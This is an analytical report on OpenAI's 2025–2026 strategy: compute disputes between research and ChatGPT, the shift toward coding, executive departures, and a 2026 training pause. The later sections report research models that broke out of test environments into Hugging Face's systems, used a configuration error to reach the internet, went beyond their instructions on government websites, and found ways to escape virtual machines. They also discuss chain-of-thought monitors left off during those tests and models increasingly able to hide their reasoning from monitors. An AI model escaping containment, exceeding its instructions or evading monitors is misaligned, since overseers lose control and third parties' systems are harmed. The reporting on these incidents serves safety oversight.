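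Teams working on Sora and on DALL-E, the image generator, felt neglected because their work seemed less relevant to ChatGPT. Altman made image generation a priority in December, but the neglect may have come first. One person said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the past year. Another source said that OpenAI now treats language models as an engineering problem and gets "really big gains" from adding compute, data and better algorithms. This person said life was becoming "increasingly political" for anyone who wanted to do more speculative work outside the central teams.

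Some people on the Financial Times' list of departures left for reasons other than computing resources. Vallone's difficulty was with protecting users who had grown attached to the chatbot. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested when he left that OpenAI's economic research was shifting from impartial work to promoting the company. That is also a conflict between research and business, but one that more computing resources would not have resolved.

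Ten people are a small sample of a company this size, and those whose projects executives rejected have the most reason to talk to a reporter. But several sources independently described the same pattern, and it matches what Chen and Pachocki say in public about concentrating compute on a few priorities. The two sides disagree mainly about whether concentrating compute this way was a retreat from research.

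### Jerry Tworek's departure

The most senior researcher on the list was Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, who left in January 2026 after nearly seven years. He had run the team behind OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. He had also helped build GPT-4, ChatGPT and OpenAI's first coding models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He told colleagues in a farewell message that he was leaving to try kinds of research that were difficult to pursue at OpenAI.

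Tworek had continual learning in mind, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing what it already knows. Today's language models mostly can't do this. Their internal numbers stop changing when training ends, whatever users tell them afterwards. If a model spends an hour failing at a task before finding the answer, it will start from scratch the next time unless someone gives it notes on what happened. Tworek said there isn't a good mechanism for a model to update its knowledge after a failure, and that he wouldn't call a system AGI until it could get itself unstuck (The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*).

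People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that he had asked for more computing power and staff, and that the leadership's refusal ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. Others familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture was more promising.

Pachocki and Tworek both wanted continual learning but disagreed about whether the current method could achieve it. On Unsupervised Learning, a month or two after Tworek left, Pachocki said continual learning was what OpenAI was "working towards", and that he was a little confused by people who treated it as a neglected problem. He was thinking of in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from instructions and examples in the text it is reading, while its weights stay the same. He said this ability was what made GPT-3 exciting, and that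 larger models and more reinforcement learning keep improving it. Tworek was looking for new ways of learning and perhaps a new architecture.

### Product against research, or one bet against another

This looks mainly like a disagreement between two researchers. Nobody who described the stand-off said that Pachocki refused the chips because ChatGPT's users needed them. He preferred another line of research, and setting priorities is a chief scientist's job. Tworek's complaints also went well beyond OpenAI. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he says all the big labs are refining the same Transformer technology, the design behind nearly all language models. He blames the fight for users, but also rigid organisation charts and pay so high that researchers avoid risking their jobs.

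OpenAI had also backed an unpopular idea before, in a project that Tworek ran. Chen recalls that when the reasoning work began, colleagues asked why the company should invest in something new when pretraining followed by further training was working so well. The work went ahead because Pachocki and Sutskever believed in it, though winning over the rest of the company took a lot of effort. ChatGPT was already a huge success by then, so a popular product didn't stop OpenAI from making a large and risky research bet. But the story also suggests that such a bet needs a supporter at the very top. Superalignment lost its supporter when Sutskever left, and Tworek's main opponent was the chief scientist.

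Still, commercial pressure can influence a scientific decision even if nobody mentions customers. Suppose a lab must choose between two projects, again with invented numbers. Improving existing models has an 80 per cent chance of a gain worth 10 within a year, an expected value of 8. Developing a new way of learning has a 15 per cent chance of a gain worth 100 in four years, an expected value of 15. If the lab discounts future gains by 10 per cent a year, the first project is worth 7.3 today and the second 10.2, so it picks the new way of learning. But a lab that fears losing its customers to Google may discount future gains by 30 per cent a year. The projects are then worth 6.2 and 5.3, so it picks the safer work on existing models.

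The two labs in this example agree about the science and differ only in how long they can wait for results. A former employee similarly told the Financial Times that companies in a "cut-throat race" want the best model every quarter and therefore stick to what they know will work. Pachocki may simply have thought Tworek's idea was unlikely to succeed, in which case he would have said no however long OpenAI could wait for results. Only the two of them and a few colleagues know how much the race influenced the decision.

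Tworek has since founded Core Automation, which is developing new learning algorithms, and architectures that it hopes will scale better than Transformers, according to The Decoder. By August it was looking for up to $500 million and had hired people from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Axios (2026) reported. Sara Hooker's start-up, Adaption Labs, is also pursuing models that keep adapting, according to Fortune (2026). A shortage of money can't fully explain OpenAI's refusal, because $500 million is under 3 per cent of what the company spent on research and development in 2025. But an equal share for each of 300 projects would be a third of 1 per cent, so if Tworek wanted anything like $500 million, he was asking for about eight times the average, and many other researchers would have liked the same. Investors' interest means that somebody will probably test his idea, though it doesn't show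 that the idea is right.

### Chen's rebuttal

Chen denied this to the Financial Times, saying that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment" and includes "hundreds of bottom-up projects" on questions that go beyond any single product. He added that releasing products improves the science because researchers get feedback sooner and have to be more rigorous.

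Chen had been saying similar things before the article. On Core Memory he called OpenAI a pure AI research company at its core and said that it puts more compute into exploration than into training the models it releases. Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of research computing in 2024 supports this. He also warned against rushing out small updates to get ahead of a rival for a few weeks, because finding the next big method matters much more. Altman's memo about catching up with a rival went out the same day. Chen said that OpenAI will find it easy to make money if it does the best research.

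Pachocki supports him with a detail the Financial Times' sources didn't mention. He said most of OpenAI's research had gone into future kinds of AI that the ChatGPT of 2023 didn't really represent, and that research had increasingly "decoupled" from short-term product strategy. For a long time, OpenAI treated coding tools as a secondary product while its researchers gave coding and reasoning a much higher priority. One would expect the opposite if ChatGPT's needs had been setting the research agenda.

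Chen helps decide how OpenAI allocates its chips, so he was defending his own decisions, but he is also one of the few people who have seen all the numbers. He used a broad definition of long-term research. Outside estimates for 2025 put all research and training together at only half to two-thirds of OpenAI's computing budget, so for long-term research alone to be a majority, Chen must count most of the work on language models as long-term.

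### Why both accounts can be true

OpenAI has a good reason to count it that way. It hopes to have a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it expects to get there by improving its language models. Pachocki said the quality of the current model would soon become a main factor in how fast research goes, because the models would do much of the research. A training run that produces a better language model therefore moves OpenAI towards AGI, gives it a tool for the next experiment and improves ChatGPT.

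The employees were thinking of research outside the language-model teams. A researcher working on video or a new architecture sees those teams get the chips and concludes that the company is putting ChatGPT first. The table shows how OpenAI's research budget could grow while that researcher's budget shrinks. The totals roughly follow the published estimates, but the division between kinds of research is invented.

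| Units of compute | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model research and training | 60 | 140 |
| All other research | 40 | 20 |
| Serving users | 35 | 120 |
| Research as a share of the total | 74% | 57% |

In this example, Chen can truthfully say that research gets most of the compute, and he could add that research compute grew by 60 per cent in a year. The employees are also right that other research lost half of its compute while the company's total more than doubled. Research's share of the total also fell as serving's share rose, which neither side emphasised.

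OpenAI could settle much of this dispute by publishing its monthly chip use, with separate figures for serving, for training models it released, for language-model experiments meant for a release within a year, and for everything else. The last two figures matter most because "long-term research" can mean almost anything without a time frame. It would also help to know how many credits each group requested and received, and how often executives gave a team too few for its smallest useful experiment. Neither Chen nor the people who spoke to the Financial Times gave any of these numbers.

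The dates of the refusals would help to show whether they came from Pachocki's scientific judgement or from competitive pressure. The merit of the projects waiting for chips can't have changed much between October and December 2025, so if approvals for work outside language models fell sharply once Gemini 3 came out, competition was probably the cause. If approvals had already been low for a year or more, Pachocki's view of the science would be the better explanation.

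## OpenAI's 2026 turn from ChatGPT towards coding and business customers

In March 2026, about three months after Altman told staff to put ChatGPT first, Fidji Simo told them that OpenAI had to concentrate on productivity tools, especially for businesses. Over the next few months, the company closed its video app, merged the ChatGPT and Codex teams, and lost several of its most senior managers. Anthropic had pulled ahead with programmers and business customers, and in September Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, asked Brockman whether ChatGPT's success was partly to blame because it had distracted OpenAI and used up its chips.

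### The first Codex and the second

In 2021, OpenAI released Codex, a model that turned plain-language requests into code. GitHub used it in Copilot, a tool that suggests code as programmers type. According to *Your Robot Dev Team*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI dropped Codex in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's success, and revived the name in 2025 for a coding agent.

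OpenAI had a more ordinary reason to retire Codex than the launch of ChatGPT, despite the timing. It told developers to switch to GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, which could also write code and so reduced the need for a specialised model. Programmers still lacked a good OpenAI product for working on a whole codebase, and many copied code back and forth between ChatGPT and their files.

OpenAI's researchers kept working on coding throughout, and by Pachocki's account they gave it a much higher priority than the product side did. In an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said the problem was that OpenAI's models had the best results in programming competitions, where each problem is short and clearly stated, but had no exposure to the messy code that companies run on. He said OpenAI got serious about this around mid-2025. A team listed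 how real work differs from a competition and built training environments to match, including some in which the model gets interrupted in odd ways.

The scores of codex-1, the model behind the 2025 agent, fit his account. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, codex-1 solved 72.1 per cent on the first try, compared with 69.7 per cent for o3, OpenAI's general reasoning model. With eight tries each, they solved 83.8 and 83.6 per cent respectively. The extra training made the model a little more reliable on the first try but hardly changed how many problems it could solve in eight tries. OpenAI already had a capable model but had done too little to adapt it to programmers' work.

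A shortage of chips doesn't explain that well. Collecting realistic tasks and watching where programmers get stuck takes product managers and engineers, and in 2023 and 2024 ChatGPT was the obvious place for them to work. Success may also have made people complacent. Brockman told Kantrowitz that his scariest moment at OpenAI was the holiday party after ChatGPT's launch, when he sensed that people felt "we won". So ChatGPT probably hurt OpenAI's coding business more by drawing attention away from it than by taking chips from coding research.

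### Altman's case for a billion users

In March 2025, Altman told Stratechery that a site with a billion daily users would be worth more in five years than the best model. He expected AI, like the transistor, to spread into everything and become cheap, so a model alone would not set a company apart. Most models would quickly become commodities, he said, "except the very, very leading edge". He saw lasting advantages in a giant internet company, the cheapest inference, and the best research. The internet company would need perhaps three or four services as big as ChatGPT, sold in one subscription, and an AI personalised enough that users would want to take it to other companies' sites.

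That plan helps explain why OpenAI soon had so many projects. Altman said the company turned down almost everything, but he didn't think it could succeed by doing only one thing. He was daunted by how many things it had to do well.

Thompson urged Altman to focus more on consumers and sell advertising, and asked whether the API was a distraction from an opportunity as large as Facebook's. Altman kept the API. He said he would rather charge a lot of money for an automated software engineer than earn "some number of dimes" from ads. But he said that no one was doing agentic coding "for real yet", and that OpenAI's models needed a little longer. Anthropic had released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, the month before.

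Altman had therefore identified the business that OpenAI would later pursue. He seems to have underestimated how much customers would pay for the most advanced models, the one exception he had made to his rule about commodities. The second-best model is fine for someone asking a chatbot for a recipe, but a company whose programmers cost it $100 an hour will pay for a slightly better coding agent if it saves each of them a few hours a month.

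ChatGPT's lead in the consumer market also proved less secure than Altman had hoped. In the year to May 2026, its share of AI web traffic fell from 86.7 to 64.5 per cent while Gemini's rose from 5.7 to 21.5 per cent, according to SimilarWeb figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*. ChatGPT still grew to more than 900 million weekly users because the whole market was growing. Altman's forecast about the billion-user site was for 2030, so it may still prove right. By early 2026, though, OpenAI was behind in coding and under pressure in the consumer market.

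### Simo and the "side quests"

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that Simo would become chief executive of applications, reporting to Altman. She was running the grocery-delivery company Instacart, had earlier run the Facebook app, and already sat on OpenAI's board. She took over the product and business teams that summer, and Altman said he would concentrate on research, computing and safety. The arrangement resembled the one O'Reilly and Tushman recommend, but the two sides shared one stock of chips, and the applications side was spreading its efforts more widely.

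In 2025 OpenAI released the Sora video app and the Atlas web browser, and announced a hardware project with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. Current and former employees said the company had lost much of its focus that year and its structure had become a mess, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Tangermann in *Panicked OpenAI Execs Cutting Projects as Walls Close In*. CTech quotes senior officials saying a strategy of "doing everything all at once" had put OpenAI on the defensive.

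Altman, Simo and finance chief Sarah Friar spent early 2026 reviewing OpenAI's projects. They decided to invest in Codex, which they could sell to businesses, and in a desktop "super app" built from a simplified ChatGPT, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*. They also kept the advertising project, so they were still pursuing consumer revenue.

Simo then told staff that "we cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests" and that OpenAI had to "nail productivity", particularly for businesses. She said the company was acting as if it were in a code red, though she doubted it made sense to declare a code for everything. In the December emergency, OpenAI had sought a better chatbot to counter Google, then its main threat. Staff now had to turn towards coding and office work to counter Anthropic.

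In December, Altman wanted to pause Sora for eight weeks. OpenAI later closed it permanently. Futurism reported that the company wanted Sora's computing power for the next generation of models. Disney had signed a $1 billion deal with OpenAI in December, and executives from the two companies were discussing a project linked to Sora half an hour before news of the closure came out. The deal collapsed, which will make other large companies more careful about building on OpenAI's newer products.

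Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI chose to cut Sora for a technical reason: it was on a different branch of the "tech tree" from the GPT models and was built very differently. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's image generator because it runs on the GPT architecture, as does speech. When OpenAI improves the main model or the software that trains it, much of the benefit can carry over to images, speech and code. Sora needed its own training runs and specialists, and it earned little.

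But Sora was also a research project, and some scientists think models trained on video will learn how the physical world behaves in a way that text models can't. Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text, and Brockman answered, "absolutely, yes", adding that a lab has to choose. OpenAI kept a smaller Sora research programme for robotics. In the same round of cuts it halted OpenAI for Science, and it shelved an adult mode for ChatGPT after staff, advisers and investors objected. Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI for Science, and Bill Peebles, who led Sora, left.

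The science unit wasn't a consumer project, so its closure suggests that OpenAI was more concerned with concentrating its resources on one family of models than with choosing between products and research. Researchers working outside that family had complained to the Financial Times about the same priority a month before Simo's warning, when executives were still emphasising ChatGPT.

OpenAI had shortened its list of priorities, but Brockman said it would still not have enough computing power for the two that remained, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems.

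### One product team under Brockman

Simo went on medical leave in early April, and Brockman took over products temporarily. In May the company made the change permanent and merged ChatGPT, Codex and the developer API into one organisation. Brockman told staff that the aim was "to execute with maximum focus toward the agentic future", in a memo quoted in EMARKETER's *OpenAI consolidates product teams around all-in-one AI experiences*.

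Thibault Sottiaux, the engineer who had led Codex, took charge of the core product for consumers, businesses and developers. Turley, who had run ChatGPT since its launch, moved to products for businesses and critical industries. Brockman remained responsible for data centres and other infrastructure. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Next Web points out that investors would find a single platform easier to understand than a collection of apps.

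There is also a good engineering argument for the merger. A chatbot team can build a website around a finished model, but an agent needs a "harness", the software that gives the model files and tools, runs its commands and shows it the results. If the harness reports an error in a form that was not in the model's training data, the model may repeat the mistake until it runs out of time. Researchers therefore have to train the model with the harness in mind, and the product team has to know what the model learned. Brockman said OpenAI had several slightly different harnesses and was combining them into one. He also said that its researchers, while developing a model, now think about how people will use it.

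OpenAI's weakness in coding counts against keeping research and products far apart. It arose partly because researchers aimed at competition problems and knew too little about customers' work. The company needed more contact with users, though with different users from the ones ChatGPT had brought in.

A merged team has to decide which users' needs come first. In July the Codex desktop app became the new ChatGPT desktop app, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese report based on interviews with people who built Codex. Every's *The Urge to Merge (ChatGPT and Codex)* (2026) describes objections from some of the heaviest users. Thompson suggested to Brockman that OpenAI was "shipping the internal org chart", making customers live with a design that suited the company. An accountant who wants a quick answer and a programmer supervising several agents need quite different interfaces,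 even if both use the same model.

### The executives who left

Simo stepped down permanently in July for health reasons but stayed on as an adviser. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reported that Brockman would oversee the ChatGPT business. In August, Lightcap, the former chief operating officer who had defended the December code red, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, announced that they were leaving. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reported that Dresser had been at OpenAI for only eight months when Brockman phoned to tell her that her time there was ending. Dali Rajic, from the security company Wiz, replaced her.

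A source told Axios, in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, that the shake-up was a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Another described Brockman as "a founder in founder mode" who was trying to push OpenAI past Anthropic in sales to businesses. Brockman publicly called the shake-up a change of focus. These explanations don't cover Simo, whose illness is reason enough for her departure. Several of the others who left that summer worked on safety and ethics.

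Business Insider had counted 14 executive departures in 2026 by late August, according to eWeek. "Underperforming" is a surprising description of the person in charge of revenue, since sales were growing fast at the time, but a company can grow quickly and still lose ground to a faster rival. The turnover weakens one benefit of the original arrangement with Simo, who was supposed to run the business so that Altman could focus on research. A little over a year later, that job had passed to a cofounder who was also responsible for building OpenAI's computing capacity.

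### What Altman conceded, and the revenue figures

In July, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, told employees that the company had fallen behind Anthropic in coding and needed to catch up, according to 赵's *OpenAI年化收入提速* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In August, Altman told TIME, "We clearly had some missteps as a company," and named both product direction and pretraining, in a passage quoted by eWeek.

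The failure in pretraining is harder to blame on ChatGPT. A better base model would have improved both the chatbot and the coding agent, so even a product-first company had good reason to want one. In April, Brockman said a coming model, known inside OpenAI as Spud, was a new base that drew on about two years of research. That is a long wait, but pretraining can go wrong for scientific and engineering reasons at any lab, regardless of how many consumers it serves. ChatGPT may have contributed indirectly if competition for its users made OpenAI prefer shorter training runs, as Epoch AI suspects happened with GPT-5.

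TIME also reported that in July OpenAI's business revenue exceeded its consumer revenue for the first time. Consumers had accounted for about 60% of revenue at the start of the year, and Friar had expected the two to be equal only by the end of it, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report. By July, OpenAI's total annualised revenue was above $40 billion, compared with more than $65 billion at Anthropic.

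The consumer business was still growing. CTech gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $20 billion, but the audited figure was $13.07 billion, so CTech's figure is presumably the annual rate OpenAI had reached by December. On that assumption, the revenue split at the start of 2026 and an even split in July give the following figures.

| Annualised revenue | Start of 2026 | July 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
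| Consumer | $12bn | about $20bn | about 67% |
| Business | $8bn | about $20bn | about 150% |

Business customers supplied roughly $12 billion of the $20 billion increase, and consumers the other $8 billion. Growth of two-thirds in seven months would be strong for a company that had lost consumers' interest.

Reports of OpenAI's revenue growth in July differ, though both cite CNBC. IT之家 reports that consumer revenue rose by 20 per cent and business revenue by 32 per cent, while 杨, in *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”*, gives 20 per cent as the growth of the whole company. If the company-wide figure is right, and the two businesses had about equal revenue in June, consumer revenue grew by only about 8 per cent. This matters for the argument over ChatGPT because growth of 8 per cent would mean that the consumer business was already falling well behind, whereas 20 per cent would mean that better products were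 lifting both businesses.

The consumer and business markets also overlap more than the figures show. Companies buy ChatGPT for their staff, some presumably because the staff already use it at home. This revenue appears under business, but OpenAI partly owes it to its consumer audience.

### Brockman's defence of the billion users

In his September interview with Stratechery, Brockman said there was "some truth" to Thompson's criticism that OpenAI had been late to agents. He also said that chat is "not necessarily aligned with more intelligent models", because people who use it in place of a search engine may not notice that a new model is smarter.

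To see why, suppose an old model gets each step of a task right 98 per cent of the time, a new one 99.5 per cent, and a single mistake ruins the task.

| Model | One question | A task of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 98% | 36% |
| New | 99.5% | 78% |

Someone who asks one question at a time will hardly notice the difference between the old model and the new one, but the new model will usually finish a 50-step job that the old one would usually fail. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the gap may be smaller, though reliability still matters much more for long tasks than for short ones.

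A lab that judges its models by chat users' reactions will therefore learn little about the improvements that matter most for agents, and much more about tone and friendliness. OpenAI had learned from GPT-4o how strongly users react to those two qualities. This skewed feedback is probably the best argument that a billion chat users can hold a lab back, because it would be a problem even if the lab had plenty of chips and excellent managers.

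Brockman answered that the billion users are "an investment" that will pay off as models improve. He argued that people will ask an agent to book tickets or a haircut as well as to finish a spreadsheet, and that the product can show them what else it could do if they connected their email or calendar. He thinks the words "consumer" and "enterprise" will lose much of their meaning. OpenAI wanted to build one system for both home and work instead of treating them separately.

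This is more convincing for distribution than for training. OpenAI can put a new agent in front of a huge audience without paying to find customers, and the 2025 version of Codex was available inside ChatGPT. People who already trust ChatGPT with health questions may also be more willing to let it use their computers. But ordinary chats contain few examples of someone supervising a long piece of work, so ChatGPT's users were little help in training agents until some of them began using agents.

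Usage figures since then partly support Brockman. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June, according to 机器之心. In July OpenAI announced 10 million users for Codex and ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI launches small business program*). By mid-October the two products had more than 40 million weekly users combined. OpenAI would not have grown this much if it had missed its chance with agents.

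OpenAI had released Astra, which was much better at operating ordinary software, in September, and made GPT-6 more widely available in October. That makes it hard to tell how much of the growth came from better models and how much from ChatGPT's audience. The July change of desktop app may also have moved some people into the new products without their really choosing to switch. Even if all 40 million users came from ChatGPT, they would be only about 3 per cent of its 1.2 billion weekly users.

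It would help to know how many of the 40 million began as ordinary ChatGPT users, how many still give the agent work after three months, and how many pay. If most are programmers and office workers whose employers bought the service, OpenAI could have attracted them with a much smaller consumer business, but Brockman's investment is succeeding if millions started with free chat and now pay for an agent.

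If the agent became popular with ChatGPT's users, OpenAI could again run short of chips. Suppose each task costs 50 cents to run. If 1 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users gave the agent one task a day, the bill would be about $2.2 billion a year. At 10 per cent it would be about $22 billion, more than two-fifths of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so OpenAI would have to raise the money from advertising or new subscriptions, limit use of the agent, or take chips from research.

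## OpenAI's pause in training after a safety failure in 2026

In July 2026, a research model that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training that summer and stopped it again in September. This was a bad time to slow down, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had fallen behind its rival Anthropic. The Chinese business site Yicai reported that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18 per cent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and that some shareholders were disappointed. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the same three months. The summer was therefore a fair test of whether a company that was behind its rival would slow down for safety.

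### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI stopped different kinds of work for different lengths of time. Its main account of the first slowdown is *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026.

| Work affected | When it stopped | What OpenAI wanted before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Right after the incident; runs restarted one by one | A safer way to run code, and a check of each workload |
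| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Stronger security and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August | More evidence from smaller runs that the models were aligned |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models | 25 September to 23 October | Tighter containment, with no internet access in training |

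Smaller training runs continued in August, and so did work on products for customers, Fortune (2026) reported.

The break-in at Hugging Face was only one reason for the August slowdown. OpenAI's next flagship model, Astra, had no part in the break-in, but on 7 August the company concluded that the model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release, according to 杨. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

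OpenAI's management seems to have made the decision on its own. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay Astra. Altman said that no single event had led to the decision and pointed to a series of research findings. In remarks to TIME quoted by the blog thezvi, he said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was "a good time to slow down".

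In July OpenAI had described the break-in mainly as a security incident, caused by models fixated on passing a test. By late August it was also calling the models' behaviour misaligned. This matters because a model that is willing to cheat will look for another security hole even after better security closes the first.

OpenAI's August safeguards did not hold for long. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the second pause to a research model that used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had also gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer.

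Training restarted on 23 October, this time without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack the new environments, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Those are serious faults, and it was much better to find them during a pause.

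OpenAI judged for itself when to restart. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition outsiders could not check. Some online commenters cited by Yicai wondered whether labs would start using safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. The suspicion is hard to disprove, but OpenAI published a long and embarrassing incident report and let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour. The groups studied what had gone wrong in July, which is a different question from whether OpenAI was ready to resume.

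### A monitor that was not running

OpenAI already had a tool that might have prevented the break-in, called chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI's reasoning models write out their thinking as they work, and another AI system reads it and alerts people to signs of trouble. OpenAI used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the monitors were not running on the tests that led to the break-in. Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company had underestimated the model, 杨 reports.

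OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. This probably overstates how well the system it had in July would have performed, because engineers have since improved the monitor using what they learned from the incident. An internal team had also noticed some of the misbehaviour in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance, and testing resumed.

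The failure is hard to attribute to ChatGPT. OpenAI never intended to release the model responsible, and the tests were meant to measure dangerous abilities. OpenAI's customers had better protection than its research systems. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A company with hundreds of millions of users has strong reasons to put safeguards around its product, but OpenAI had not applied the same care to its experiments.

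The shortage of chips may still have played a part. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers. If a lab uses 30,000 chips to run models that use tools, monitoring them all would take another 6,000 chips and would find nothing on most days. OpenAI has not said that it left the monitor off to save chips, but it did say that it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. A lab with spare chips would have had less reason to limit monitoring in this way.

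### What the pause cost

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its finding about the model's hacking ability. Even if Astra had been ready to launch on the day of the finding, the delay was less than four weeks. In a post that traeai copied, Altman had said that new models would still arrive soon and that the pause "impacts further-out releases".

For those later models, the two pauses in reinforcement learning totalled about six of the fourteen weeks between the security alert of 19 July and the restart on 23 October. The delay could be shorter, because researchers had other work to do in the meantime. It could also be longer, because the largest run lost at least 66 days after 18 August if it did not begin until 23 October. In August, OpenAI's executives gave no estimate of the delay.

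Research activity stayed high, and Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August experiments per researcher reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The investigation was also cheap by OpenAI's standards. Experts told Fortune that it probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing. OpenAI has about $50 billion to spend on compute in 2026, which averages more than $15 million every three hours. The lasting burdens are the monitoring and the slower, more restricted way of running experiments.

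Customer demand soon strained OpenAI's supply of chips again. By 11 September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. It may also have taken chips from research, as it did in March 2025 to serve a popular image generator.

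### Pachocki's case for slowing down

Three days after Astra's announcement, Pachocki argued in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. Based on OpenAI's internal results, he expected that the recent speed of progress could continue into that stage.

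Pachocki thinks alignment training can fail when a model meets situations unlike those it trained on, and researchers have no good theory to predict when, so they depend on checking what models do, above all by reading their chains of thought. These checks are becoming less reliable because models now mix their private reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can solve more problems without writing anything down. The monitoring OpenAI failed to switch on in July may therefore be less useful by the time it is running everywhere.

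He wants labs to scale only as fast as their confidence in safety allows, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. The labs' own safety frameworks would then become mandatory standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also wants automated researchers to focus on alignment and monitoring, with people still involved. In Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), he says OpenAI has been discussing possible standards with outside organisations.

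Pachocki says OpenAI is focusing on building an automated researcher because that is the only way to stay at the frontier. He doubts that greatly accelerating the research is right for the field as a whole, but he does not propose that OpenAI stop, and he thinks people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against other AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes his warning as odd coming from the head of research at "the company shipping fastest".

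At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with rival labs, Siddiqui reports. His position is less contradictory than it looks, because a lab can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be reluctant to go first. If a lab six weeks behind its rival pauses alone for four weeks, it falls ten weeks behind, but if both pause, the gap stays at six.

Any agreement would have to be voluntary for now, because President Trump said later that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI's own restraint also depends partly on its competitors, because its framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to The Rundown AI.

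### The safety staff who left

While OpenAI was moving researchers and chips into safety work, it was losing people who had led it. Axios reports the departures of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, also left. He had run the Mission Alignment team until February, when OpenAI closed it and reassigned its handful of members, calling this routine reorganisation. Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation when those models were escaping their test environments.

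Brockman publicly attributed that summer's departures to a change of focus. That might explain why a sales chief left, but it does little to explain why the head of safety systems did. Axios gives no individual reasons for the departures, so they don't prove a dispute over safety. But OpenAI was rebuilding its safeguards without several of the people who knew the old ones best.

At the start of October, during the second pause, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they said the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and they feared it would retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denied this and said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI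 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's phrase "breach of trust".

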